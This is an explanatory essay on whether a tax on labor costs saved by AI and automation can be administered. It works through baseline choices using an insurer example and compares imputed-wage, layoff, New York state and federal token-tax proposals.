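# Can a tax on the labor costs saved by automation be administered?

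## What an automation savings tax would measure

An automation savings tax is a proposed tax on the labor costs that a firm avoids when machines or software do work that people would otherwise do for pay. The firm would be taxed on what its labor would have cost without the technology, minus what its labor actually costs. The idea is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), and there are now many alternatives to it. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, groups the options by who pays and lists four that fall on employers: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labor and capital, a layoff tax, and a surcharge for displaced workers.

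A tax's base is the amount to which the government applies the rate. The base of an ordinary payroll tax is wages, which an employer can look up in its own records. The base of a tax on saved labor is the difference between what the employer would have spent on labor without automation and what it did spend. The first amount has to be estimated, because the employer never spent it.

### Why anyone wants to tax the savings

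The argument begins with public revenue. In the United States, employees owe federal income tax on their wages, and employee and employer each pay 7.65 percent of the wage in payroll tax, 15.3 percent in total. Payroll taxes fund Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). In *The future of tax policy*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes bring in roughly 36 percent of federal revenue. Individual income taxes bring in 49 percent, about a fifth of which comes from business and investment income. Excluding that fifth leaves 39 percent, which brings labor's share to 75 percent. This slightly overstates the share because it counts retirement income as labor income.

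Later budget figures are similar. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?* reports that individual income taxes provided 51 percent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, payroll taxes a third and corporate income taxes about 9 percent. The corporate share then fell to 6 percent in the seven months to April 2026, or $197 billion of $3,320 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Withheld taxes, most of them from paychecks, provided $2,228 billion, about two thirds of the total.

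When a firm replaces a clerk with software, the government loses two taxes on that clerk's pay, unless the clerk finds similar work elsewhere. It gains some tax on the firm's higher profit, but probably at a lower rate. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives the top federal rates as 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on corporate income and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. It also notes that many owners hold their capital in tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments. Economists at the Budget Lab at Yale, whose findings appear in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), estimate that rapid AI growth would bring in roughly twice as much extra revenue if labor kept its 2026 share of income.

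### Does the tax code favor machines?

A second complaint is about incentives. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes an essay in which Gates writes that "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Advocates of this view often cite an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They compared effective tax rates, which measure the tax on each type of income after deductions and allowances. *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (Brookings, 2020) summarizes a draft of their work in which labor faced an effective rate above 28.5 percent, while equipment and software faced about 5 percent. Critics now cite a labor rate of about 25 percent from the work.

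Acemoglu and his coauthors blame much of the gap on depreciation rules. Depreciation spreads the deduction for a purchase over the years the asset is in use. Between 2002 and 2017 Congress repeatedly let firms take more of the deduction early, and in 2025 it made full "expensing" of equipment permanent, which lets a firm deduct the whole price in the year of purchase. By the draft's estimate, the ideal rates would instead tax capital more than labor, at 22 percent and 9 percent.

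*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) compares two businesses. One pays $500,000 over ten years for a machine, perhaps by repaying a loan, and deducts the full amount in the first year. The other pays an employee $500,000 over the same period and deducts the pay as it goes. At a 21 percent tax rate, each saves $105,000 in tax, but the machine's buyer gets the full saving in the first year. If the employer deducts $50,000 at the start of each year, and money a year from now is worth 5 percent less than money today, the employer's savings are worth about $85,000. The machine's tax advantage is then about $20,000, or 4 percent of its price, which is significant but smaller than "25 percent against 5" might suggest.

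Adam Michel of the Cato Institute and two analysts at the Tax Foundation, organizations that generally favor lower taxes, deny that the tax code favors machines over workers. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* points out that firms can fully deduct wages in the year they pay them, and argues that letting firms deduct a machine in the year they buy it is therefore equal treatment. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* adds that firms historically had to spread their deductions for capital over time, which lost them part of the value, and that they still do for most long-lived assets.

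The dispute is over whether a firm should deduct a machine's cost when it spends the cash or as the machine wears out, not over what the current rule is. If the firm pays for the machine up front, expensing matches the deduction to the payment exactly, just as the wage deduction does. If the firm borrows, it gets the deduction before it has spent its own cash, which is one reason Wamhoff and colleagues also want to limit the deduction for interest.

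Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, makes the more technical objection that an investment that only breaks even bears no tax under full expensing. Suppose the tax rate is 21 percent and investors need a 5 percent return to break even. If a $100 machine brings in $105 a year later, its owner saves $21 in tax now and pays $22.05 then, which is worth $21 today, so the two cancel. If the machine brings in $150 instead, the owner still saves $21 now but pays $31.50 later, which is worth $30 today. The net tax is $9 in today's value, or 21 percent of the gain beyond break-even. Expensing should therefore produce a low effective rate on ordinary investment, and that low rate is weak evidence of how heavily the government taxes large profits.

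Michel also combines the corporate and shareholder taxes. A corporation pays 21 percent on its profit, and a shareholder then pays up to 23.8 percent on what is left, for a combined top rate of roughly 40 percent. The top rate on labor is 40.8 percent. But the rates are this close only for owners who pay both taxes. Pension accounts and endowments mostly don't pay the second, and Wamhoff and colleagues point out that unrealized gains permanently escape income tax when the asset passes to heirs.

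Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), observes that a US firm makes social security payments for every worker but none for AI. Michel concedes this asymmetry and calls it the only significant one left in a firm's choice between capital and labor. But he argues that workers bear most of the employer's half of this payroll tax through lower pay, so a clerk costs the firm about as much as without the tax. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which disagrees with Michel on most tax questions, also accepts that workers bear most of the employer's half.

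If workers bear the payroll tax through lower wages, the tax gives firms little extra reason to automate. The revenue argument still holds, because the government stops collecting the tax when the wages stop, no matter who bears it. The dispute over depreciation also matters little for a firm that rents its AI by subscription, because the fee is an operating cost, deductible like a wage.

### The formula

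Suppose a legislature decides to tax the savings. The base would be:

**gross savings = wage × (counterfactual labor − actual labor)**

Counterfactual labor is the labor the firm would have used had it not adopted the technology. A legislature could also choose a net version:

**net savings = gross savings − cost of the technology**

Whether to tax gross or net savings depends on the tax's purpose. A government that wants to replace lost payroll tax will prefer gross savings, since a clerk's payroll tax never depended on the price of software. Net savings, which subtract the cost of the software, are closer to what the firm gained. Applying a payroll tax rate to gross savings amounts to taxing an imputed wage, which tax law treats as paid although no one received it.

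Employers already have much of the data the formula needs. They report wages when they file payroll taxes, they know their headcount, and their invoices show what they spend on AI, at least where the vendor bills for it separately. But no record shows how many staff a firm would have had without automation, so the tax authority has to estimate that number or set it by a rule. This number is called the baseline, and the simplest one is last year's headcount.

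### One insurer, three tax bills

Suppose an insurer with 100 claims clerks, each earning $50,000, buys an AI system for $600,000. A year later it has 70 clerks, and they handle 20 percent more claims than the 100 did. To apply the tax, the government would have to determine how many clerks' work the AI replaced.

Measured against last year's headcount, the insurer saved 30 jobs, worth $1.5 million in wages. But it is processing more claims this year, and at the old productivity it would have needed 120 clerks. By that measure it saved 50 jobs, or $2.5 million. If the insurer had already planned, before it considered AI, to cut its staff to 85 by outsourcing some of the work, then the AI saved only 15 jobs, or $0.75 million.

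| Baseline | Clerks without AI | Jobs saved | Gross savings | Tax at 15.3% | Net savings | Tax on net savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's headcount | 100 | 30 | $1,500,000 | $229,500 | $900,000 | $137,700 |
| Old productivity, this year's claims | 120 | 50 | $2,500,000 | $382,500 | $1,900,000 | $290,700 |
| Planned outsourcing | 85 | 15 | $750,000 | $114,750 | $150,000 | $22,950 |

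The wage, the 70 clerks, the claims they handled and the $600,000 are the same in all three rows, and they are everything an auditor could check. Only the baseline differs, yet the largest bill is more than three times the smallest when the tax is on gross savings and nearly thirteen times the smallest when it is on net savings. Taxing net savings looks fairer, but it is more sensitive to errors in the baseline, because subtracting a known cost reduces the estimated saving without reducing its uncertainty in dollars.

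None of the baselines is obviously correct. Last year's headcount doesn't account for growth. The productivity baseline assumes that the extra claims would have arrived without the AI. If quicker payouts attracted new customers, the insurer would have had fewer claims without the AI and would not have needed 120 clerks. Watson recalls that cash machines cut the number of tellers per bank branch, but the number of branches rose and offset the loss. The outsourcing baseline depends on a plan that the insurer's managers might not have carried out, and the plan's figure of 85 clerks may not have allowed for the rise in claims. If the plan was to outsource 15 clerks' worth of work regardless of volume, the insurer would have needed 105 clerks this year. That would mean 35 jobs saved and a fourth possible tax bill, $267,750.

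Even the wage is uncertain. The insurer now pays a clerk $50,000, but hiring 20 more might have pushed pay up, and benefits add to the cost of employing each one. The insurer would have owed payroll tax on 30 clerks every year, so a tax that replaces it has to recur as well. But after five years, the headcount from before the AI is a poor guide to how many clerks the insurer would employ without it.

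The insurer is a fairly easy case because its staffing before and after automation can be compared and its clerks do one kind of work. Wamhoff and colleagues describe harder cases. A law firm that adopts AI may hire fewer new associates and paralegals without laying anyone off. A recession, a merger or weak demand can reduce staff in the same year a firm adopts the software. A new company has no earlier payroll to compare. A rival insurer that opened this year with AI and 70 clerks would show no savings under the headcount baseline, even though it does the same work with the same number of clerks as the first insurer. Congress could avoid that result by listing the kinds of work people can do and taxing any firm that gives such work to machines, but Wamhoff and colleagues doubt that lawmakers could agree on the list, and ideas about which tasks belong to people keep changing.

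Governments that want revenue from automation have three broad options. They can tax saved labor, which requires them to estimate a baseline or set one by law. They can tax AI use, whatever its effect on jobs, through a levy on computing power, AI sales or tokens (the small units of text or other data by which AI vendors often bill). Or they can tax profits or consumption, without counting the workers automation replaced. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to rely more on consumption taxes.

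## The case for taxing saved labor directly

Supporters of taxing saved labor directly would charge a firm roughly what the government loses in taxes when a machine or software replaces a worker. Bill Gates, who proposed this in 2017, gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on it (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). Gates argued that if a robot takes over the job, its owner or maker should pay a similar tax, with the money helping to retrain factory workers, drivers and cashiers.

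Taxing saved labor directly is attractive because it targets firms that cut their wage bill, in proportion to the cut. A firm whose new technology replaces nobody pays nothing. The money can also go to the social insurance funds that lost revenue to automation. In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, the legal scholars Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) stress this last point, concluding that ending firms' deductions for machines would not make up for the shrinking wage base that funds social insurance. They cite a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could eliminate $2.7 trillion in annual US wages, and note that workers pay between 25 and 55 percent in taxes of all kinds. That would put $675 billion to $1.5 trillion in tax revenue at risk each year. They call the method very rough, and the result is a ceiling because it assumes that firms automate everything they can and that nobody who loses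 a job finds other taxed work.

They also argue that taxes lead firms to automate when it isn't efficient. In their example, a robot costs $50,000 and a worker $45,000 before tax, but tax benefits lower the robot's cost to $40,000, so the firm buys the robot. That $10,000 benefit is invented. With the figures from the previous section, immediate expensing is worth about 4 percent of the price, or $2,000, and the employer's half of the payroll tax adds at most $3,443 to the cost of the worker. Together these just cover the $5,000 gap, and only if the employer bears the payroll tax. Taxes can therefore tip a close decision but are unlikely to explain most automation, so this argument is weaker than the one about revenue.

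### Imputed wages

The most literal way to tax saved labor is to tax the hypothetical salary that robots would receive for equivalent human work. The tax lawyer Xavier Oberson proposes such an income tax in the OECD Yearbook's *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps* (2017), with social security levies applied to the same amount. The employer or owner would pay at first, though Oberson thinks the law might one day treat the robot itself as a taxpayer.

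An employer would have to report what work its machines did and what people would have earned for doing it. The insurer from the previous section now has 70 clerks and an AI system, which together do the work that 120 clerks used to do. The AI therefore does the work of 50 clerks, who would have earned $2.5 million a year. Payroll tax on that imputed salary, at 15.3 percent, would be $382,500 a year, before any income tax.

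This equals the bill under the old-productivity baseline, but Oberson's tax depends on how many people it would take to do the machine's work, while a tax on savings depends on how many people the firm would have employed. His version is easier to audit, since auditors don't need to know whether the extra claims would have arrived without the AI, or whether the insurer had planned to outsource. But it can tax labor that nobody saved. Suppose the insurer has its AI reread ten years of old claims for signs of fraud, a job that would take 200 clerks a year. No insurer would have hired 200 clerks for that, so the government has lost no payroll tax. The equivalent human work is still worth $10 million, so under Oberson's version the insurer would owe $1.53 million in payroll tax on it. Firms will give AI more work of this kind as it gets cheaper.

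Dimitropoulou makes a similar objection in *Robot Taxation*, a 2024 book from the tax research organization IBFD. She argues that a deemed salary is hard to determine and is a broader base than the benefit an employer gets from replacing labor, and that taxing it would be inappropriate.

Oberson offers a simpler alternative, a lump-sum tax that approximates ability to pay. The employer would then report little more than how many machines it has. In 2017, members of Geneva's legislature proposed something close to this for automated checkouts. The tax lawyer Kovacev describes their bill in *A Taxing Dilemma* (2019). A shop would owe 10,000 Swiss francs a month for each automated checkout, with some relief if it also kept human cashiers. The bill never left committee. At 120,000 francs a year, the charge would have equaled the pay of two cashiers earning 60,000 francs each, far more than the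 tax on their wages.

A checkout is at least easy to count, but it is much less clear how many "machines" the insurer has when it rents AI. A tax authority could count one subscription, fifty agents running at once, or several thousand sessions in a day.

Gates's recent version avoids counting machines. In an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in late September 2026, Gates suggested that lawmakers define "a unit of labour" and charge the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a robot delivers it, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) adds that Gates expects the money to come out of what companies save by not employing people. (FICA is the federal payroll tax.)

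The tax depends heavily on the unit used to measure work. A completed task works better than an hour, because an hour of software has no natural equivalent in human hours. Suppose the unit is the number of claims one clerk handled in a year before an insurer adopted AI. Payroll tax on that clerk's $50,000 salary was $7,650, so the tax would be $7,650 per unit. If the insurer delivers 120 units this year, it owes $918,000. Subtracting the $535,500 it has already paid in payroll tax on its 70 clerks leaves $382,500 due.

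Under this reading, an employer would report its output and wages, which it already records. Nobody would have to determine why any job disappeared. The rival insurer that opened this year with AI and 70 clerks would pay the same tax as the first insurer.

This tax would require a great deal of legislation. Lawmakers would have to set a unit and a price for every kind of work, and decide whether a cracked windshield claim counts the same as a disputed injury claim. The tax would also treat productivity as fixed at its level on some past date, so an insurer whose clerks got faster because someone redesigned the forms would owe it too. In practice, it would be a tax on output with a credit for payroll tax already paid.

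Abbott and Bogenschneider suggest a way to do without units as well. Under their "corporate self-employment tax", a company would owe extra tax on its profit if the ratio of its profit to its total employee pay exceeded a level the Treasury set for its industry. The Treasury would set the rates so that the tax roughly matched the wage taxes the company avoided by automating. The employer would report profit and pay, as it already does.

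Suppose the 100 clerks are the insurer's whole staff, and before the AI it made $2 million in profit on a payroll of $5 million, a ratio of 0.4. After the AI, its payroll is $3.5 million. Its profit rises by $0.9 million, leaving aside any profit on the extra claims, because it saves $1.5 million in wages and pays $0.6 million for the software. The ratio rises to 0.83. Now suppose instead that the insurer never bought the AI but had a year with few storms, which doubled its profit to $4 million. The ratio would be 0.8, so the tax would treat good weather almost the same as the replacement of 30 clerks. Averaging over several years would reduce the effect of weather, but not of a patent, a strong brand or a monopoly, all of which also raise profit relative to pay.

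William Meisel had earlier proposed a tax based on sales per employee, because companies can manipulate profits more easily than sales. Abbott and Bogenschneider reply that such a tax would fall hardest on businesses such as discount retailers, which sell a lot and earn little on each sale.

### Taxing recorded job losses

A legislature can base the tax on the workers who actually left, rather than on an estimate of a machine's salary. The New York State Assembly's *Robot tax act* (2025), bill A3719, takes this approach. Assembly member Burke introduced it in January 2025, to apply to tax years starting in 2026, and the Assembly referred it to committee. The bill is short, and one long sentence sets out almost all of the tax.

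Any corporation subject to New York's general corporate franchise tax would owe a surcharge on top of it. Companies based elsewhere would also owe the surcharge if they have at least $1 million of receipts in New York.

For each displaced employee, the surcharge equals all state and local taxes and fees that the company and the employee paid on the employee's wage for their final year with the company. The bill lists state income tax, state unemployment insurance and local occupational taxes as examples. The surcharge doesn't include federal payroll tax.

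This is much easier to calculate than an imputed salary, because the company has a payroll record of what a real employee earned. But "final year" could mean the last twelve months or the calendar year in which the employee leaves, and for a clerk who leaves in January those give very different amounts. The employer also knows only how much income tax it withheld. The tax an employee finally owes can depend on a spouse's earnings and on deductions that the employer never sees.

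The bill applies when an employee is displaced "due to the employee's position being replaced by technology." Its definition of technology includes machinery, AI algorithms and computer applications, and is expressly open-ended, so a spreadsheet or an online booking form would qualify. The bill has no test for whether technology replaced a position. It sets no presumption, doesn't specify what evidence would be sufficient and doesn't assign the burden of proof. The state may write regulations, which would have to supply these rules.

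Suppose the bill covers insurance companies, the insurer laid off all 30 clerks, and, for illustration, wage-based state and local taxes come to 6 percent of pay. The clerks' final-year wages total $1.5 million, so the insurer would owe a surcharge of $90,000, or $3,000 per clerk. If it persuades the state that 15 of them would have lost their jobs anyway because of planned outsourcing, it owes $45,000. The calculation excludes the 20 additional clerks the insurer might have hired to handle the extra claims.

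Under the bill, the state can therefore never claim more displaced workers than the company let go, and the question for each one is yes or no. But applying the words "due to" still requires a counterfactual. To decide whether technology replaced a clerk, someone has to judge whether the clerk would still have the job without it.

The insurer would also pay the $90,000 only once, in the year of the layoffs, while the state would lose the clerks' wage taxes for as long as they are out of work. But if a clerk finds a similar job in New York within a month, the state collects both the surcharge and tax on the new wage. A one-time charge is a reasonable way to pay for a year of support or retraining, but it cannot replace ongoing payroll tax revenue.

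The *New York workforce stabilization act* (New York State Senate, 2025), bill S1854, uses job losses only to determine whether a corporation owes the tax. A corporation would owe 2 percent of its business income, roughly its taxable profit, once it had dismissed enough employees, or substantially cut their hours, because of systems that "automate, support, or replace human labor." The original plan set the threshold at 15 workers, according to a New York State Senate press release, but the amended bill bases it on the firm's size. The companion bill in the other chamber is *Assembly Bill A5429A* (New York State Senate, 2025).

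| Employees | Displaced employees that trigger the surcharge | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 250 | 25 | 10 to 25% |
| 251 to 500 | 50 | 10 to 20% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 20% |
| 1,001 or more | 250 | under 25% |

For a company with 100,000 employees, 250 is a quarter of 1 percent.

A threshold reduces the number of disputes, because the exact count matters only for firms near it. With a profit of $2.9 million, the insurer would owe $58,000 if AI displaced 25 of its clerks and nothing if AI displaced 24. Above the threshold, the tax depends on profit rather than the labor saved, so a firm that displaced 250 people and made no profit would owe nothing.

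The amended text also sets no period for counting the displaced employees and no date for counting the workforce. The insurer would be in the smallest size group if its workforce were counted before the layoffs, when it had 100 employees, but in no group if it were counted afterwards, when it had 70. A company could also ask the state to waive the surcharge because of a labor shortage, because it needs the technology for farm production in the state, or because it is a small business that could not survive without it.

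S1854 has a second surcharge, also 2 percent, on corporations that use AI for "data mining." The definition covers searches and other pattern-based analysis of any electronic database. The insurer's AI very likely does that every time it checks a claim against the customer's history, so the insurer would probably owe 2 percent of its profit even if it had kept every clerk.

Employers of more than 100 people would also have to give the state's labor department an impact assessment at least 30 days before starting to use an AI system, and another at least every two years. The assessment would include estimates of how many employees AI had already displaced and how many more the employer expected it to displace. The state could then compare these estimates with the employer's tax return, though an employer that knows this has a reason to estimate low.

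### Taxing every layoff

Abbott and Bogenschneider propose a federal tax on job losses that builds on existing state unemployment insurance. State unemployment insurance is mostly "experience rated," meaning an employer's tax rate depends on its record of layoffs. The state typically tracks the benefits it pays to a firm's former workers and raises the firm's rate as they add up. Experience rating was originally meant to make the firms with the highest turnover pay for the benefits their workers draw, and so to encourage steadier employment. No other member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finances unemployment insurance with a tax that penalizes layoffs, according to a 2013 Federal Reserve Board paper by David Ratner that Abbott and Bogenschneider cite.

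Under the proposal, the Treasury would get layoff data from the states and charge an additional tax on layoffs it found were due to automation. Determining whether automation caused a layoff is the hard part, but a legislature could skip this step and tax every layoff.

A tax on all layoffs needs no counterfactual. If the charge were one year's payroll tax for each person laid off, the insurer would owe $229,500 for its 30 clerks. Officials would need to establish only how many people it laid off and what it paid them. They would still have to distinguish layoffs from resignations and dismissals for misconduct, but state agencies already do this when people apply for unemployment benefits.

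The drawback of the tax is that it isn't tied to automation. A furniture store that laid off 30 people on the same pay in a recession would owe the same $229,500, when it is probably losing money. The insurer would owe nothing if 30 clerks retired over several years and it didn't replace them, and the rival that opened with AI and 70 clerks would never owe anything. The tax also makes hiring riskier, since a firm might owe tax if it later lays off a new employee. The tax is easier to defend as a way to make firms share the cost of unemployment than as a tax on saved labor.

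Abbott and Bogenschneider expect that firms would rush to lay people off before a law taxing job losses took effect, or even while legislators were debating it. They conclude that the law would have to measure employment from an earlier date.

### The drafting objections

Kovacev does not support the idea or most versions of it, but his main complaint is that few proponents have tried to write the law. He starts with the definition of a robot. A legislature would have to decide whether the word covers a cash machine, a piece of software, or a tool that makes an employee faster without replacing anyone. The European Parliament considered a definition of "smart" robots that required a physical form, which would exclude the insurer's claims software.

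Kovacev also doubts that courts would handle the question well. Maryland once tried to collect a tax on live entertainment from Chuck E. Cheese, a pizza chain where mechanical characters play songs. The court held that a pre-programmed robot cannot give a "performance" because it has no skill and no room for human error. Kovacev wonders how the same court would rule on a machine that composed its own music.

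The proponents haven't answered Kovacev directly, but their designs contain some replies. Oberson wants a "form neutral" definition that covers robots, bots and similar AI, based on how autonomous they are and how they affect human work. A3719 covers practically all technology. The profit-to-pay ratio doesn't refer to machines, so it needs no definition of them. A wide definition largely answers Kovacev's first point, but it makes his next objection more serious, because almost every employer uses some kind of technology and only the causal test determines which of them owe the tax.

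That objection is about the link between a machine and a lost job. A business may buy a robot without dismissing anyone, or it may lay off low-skilled workers and hire skilled ones to run the new equipment. Suppose the insurer hires five engineers at $150,000 each after laying off 30 clerks. Its payroll falls by a net $750,000, but A3719 would charge it for all 30 clerks and give no credit for the engineers. Kovacev expects such cases to require subjective judgment, which raises costs for honest firms and gives others something to exploit. He sees a similar problem with taxing the income robots generate, because officials would have to divide a company's profit between its robots and its people. He compares this to transfer pricing, the setting of prices between related companies, which is notorious for long and costly disputes.

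Abbott and Bogenschneider's best reply is that tax law already uses approximations. They compare their ratio tax to the self-employment tax, which makes small-business owners pay social security contributions as if their businesses had paid them wages. The comparison only partly supports them, because a small-business owner has actual earnings to tax, unlike a clerk replaced by automation. Other imputed amounts in tax law are closer comparisons.

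Kovacev also explains why an official list of taxable machines would be hard to maintain. South Korea has such a list for a tax credit on automation equipment. (In 2017 it decided to cut the credit by two percentage points, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax.) The list works because companies want their equipment on it and will tell the government about anything new. If listed equipment were taxed instead, companies would not report new equipment, and officials would have to track new technology themselves.

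If a robot tax is politically unavoidable, Kovacev sees two workable forms. One is to tie existing tax breaks to the wages a company pays, so that a company with fewer employees gets a smaller break. The other is a narrow tax on a technology that the law can define precisely. Nevada adopted one in 2017, a 3 percent tax on fares for rides in fully autonomous vehicles, and took the definition from an engineering standard. Kovacev concedes that narrow taxes would not help people in other jobs and would invite lobbying over which machines to tax. Nevada's tax also doesn't measure saved labor, since the state collects the same 3 percent whether or not a driver lost work.

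Dimitropoulou goes further by also rejecting special taxes on a firm's assets or turnover as stand-ins for its robots. She concludes that automation is better treated as a reason to reform business income tax as a whole. Abbott and Bogenschneider are closer to her view than the title of their article suggests, because they want to combine an automation tax with higher corporate tax rates.

### Why New York dropped its tax

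The New York legislature did not adopt the tax in S1854. In June 2026 it passed a different bill by the same sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey. The AI Labor Information Act would require employers to report each year how AI has affected their workforce, and it contains no tax. Hinchey's reason for the change has little to do with these objections. She said in the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) that people kept asking where the money from a higher corporate tax would go, and "we didn't have a clean enough answer."

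This is a little surprising, because S1854 did direct the money to retraining, workforce development, or the unemployment insurance fund. But the bill let the state's labor department decide how to divide the money among them, and it did not guarantee that a displaced clerk would receive any. Oliver Roberts, a legal scholar at Washington University who worked with Hinchey on the revision, had a more basic objection, that companies should not face a penalty for adopting technology that makes them more productive.

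Under the new bill, employers would still have to judge whether AI caused changes in their staffing. They would have to estimate how many people they displaced "due in whole or in part" to AI and how many positions they left unfilled because of it. In late July 2026, the bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature or veto.

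## The case for taxing AI use instead

A tax on AI use avoids the question of why jobs disappeared. The insurer in the running example paid $600,000 for its AI system, and the vendor's invoice records the amount. If the law taxes that amount, nobody has to estimate how many clerks the insurer would have employed without the AI.

A government could collect such a tax at several points, using records that businesses already keep for their own purposes. A data center draws electricity through a meter, and its operator records how long customers use its chips. The company running an AI model on those chips counts the tokens the model reads and writes, and bills customers for them.

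Taxing sales or tokens would also reach companies that make no profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading AI developers, are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

Some people in the industry accept the idea. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, though he admitted it would be against his own interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm would be willing to pay 10 percent on the tokens it uses.

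### How H.R. 10044 would work

The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced with two colleagues on August 6, 2026. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as taxing "artificial intelligence token usage" and setting up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor.

AI companies would pay the tax, though they could pass it on in their prices. According to a summary by a legislation-tracking service, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, it would apply to certain firms that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. Each year a company would make two calculations and pay the larger amount:

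**token amount = fair market value of tokens processed × token rate**

**transaction amount = (payments for AI services + related-party transactions) × transaction rate**

Both rates would depend on U-4, an official unemployment rate that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe none is available. While U-4 is at or below 5 percent, the token rate would be 2 percent and the transaction rate 3 percent. Osmonbekov reports the same starting figures. Above 5 percent, both rates would rise by formula. All the revenue would go into a trust fund, mainly for grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits that hire people for work such as child care and housing.

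Casar describes the rising rate as a response to job losses from AI, but U-4 doesn't measure why people are out of work, so a banking crisis would raise the tax too. If the insurer's 30 clerks all found worse-paid jobs or retired, the rate would stay at its minimum even though the government had lost payroll tax. The rate is imprecise, but setting it requires only one national statistic instead of a separate judgment about every lost job.

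At the two starting rates, a company that sells all its tokens at market price will always owe the 3 percent. The token amount is larger only when the tokens a company processes are worth more than one and a half times its sales, for instance because the company gives many away or uses them itself. The table shows a small vendor with $600,000 in sales.

| Tokens the vendor uses itself | Value of all tokens processed | 3% of sales | 2% of token value | Tax due |
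|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| $300,000 worth | $900,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| $900,000 worth | $1,500,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

In a *New York Times* interview reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar says the double calculation is meant to stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token." An earlier outline of the plan, which puresource-news reposted, would have counted tokens and computing power for the same reason.

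The bill also protects against this trick by taxing the value of tokens rather than their number. If a vendor redefines two tokens as one, its token count halves, but each new token is worth twice as much. The double calculation is more useful against bundling. A vendor might sell email, storage and AI for a single price and attribute very little of that price to the AI. Its transaction amount would fall, but the tokens its customers used would still have a market value.

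### Where estimates return

That value is hard to determine when a company gives tokens away or its own programmers use them, because there is no invoice. If the company sells the same model to others, its price list is a starting point, but big customers often get discounts. If the programmers used tokens with a list price of $10 million, and the largest customer pays 40 percent below list, the token amount could be $200,000 or $120,000, depending on which price is used. A model that the company hasn't released has no price.

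Dealings between related companies raise the same problem. An AI developer could sell its own subsidiary access to a model for a nominal price, and the subsidiary could build the model into a product the bill might not treat as an AI service. H.R. 10044 therefore counts related-party transactions. Counting them at the price the two companies chose would achieve little, so officials would need to use the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. This is the arm's-length standard used in transfer pricing.

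The third estimate concerns open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model on their own machines without paying the developer for each use. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company deploying such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs."

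An insurer that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would therefore owe tax if the model replaced clerks, but not if it only helped them. This test is close to the causal test in New York's A3719. It also requires a baseline, because an insurer that handles 20 percent more claims with the same payroll has either reduced its workforce costs or kept them level, depending on the baseline used.

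Much less money depends on the answer, though. If renting an equivalent model would cost $200,000, a 2 percent tax on that value is $4,000, which is hardly worth a lawsuit. All three estimates leave room for argument, but they are easier than estimating how many clerks a firm would have employed without automation, because AI companies sell tokens every day and there are usually market prices to compare.

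### What the insurer would pay

The 3 percent tax on the insurer's $600,000 purchase is $18,000. Under the headcount baseline, the government lost $229,500 in payroll tax on the 30 clerks, nearly thirteen times as much. Matching that loss would take a rate of about 38 percent, or 64 percent or 19 percent under the other two baselines. A legislature that wants an AI-use levy to replace lost payroll tax still needs a rough estimate of how much labor AI saves, but only as an average for the economy, not for each firm.

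Casar has called slower use of AI a feature of the tax plan. When an interviewer raised it as a complaint, he replied that workers need time and that Congress should remove the incentive to automate their jobs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that higher costs would discourage adoption, especially by small firms.

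Both sides probably expect too much of a 3 percent tax. The insurer saves $900,000 a year after paying for the AI, and the $18,000 tax would take 2 percent of that. Even at a tax rate of 38 percent, the insurer would be $670,500 ahead and would still automate. The tax would change only close decisions, unless high unemployment pushed the rate much higher.

Falling prices create a bigger problem for revenue. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two consecutive years. That figure is probably too high, but a much smaller drop would matter. If the price fell tenfold and the insurer used the same number of tokens, it would pay $60,000 for its AI and the tax would raise $1,800. The lost payroll tax would still be $229,500. Cheaper AI makes automation more profitable and reduces the spending the government can tax. At a given tax rate, revenue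 will grow only if AI use rises faster than prices fall, so Casar's argument that an AI tax would grow as unemployment grows depends on that happening.

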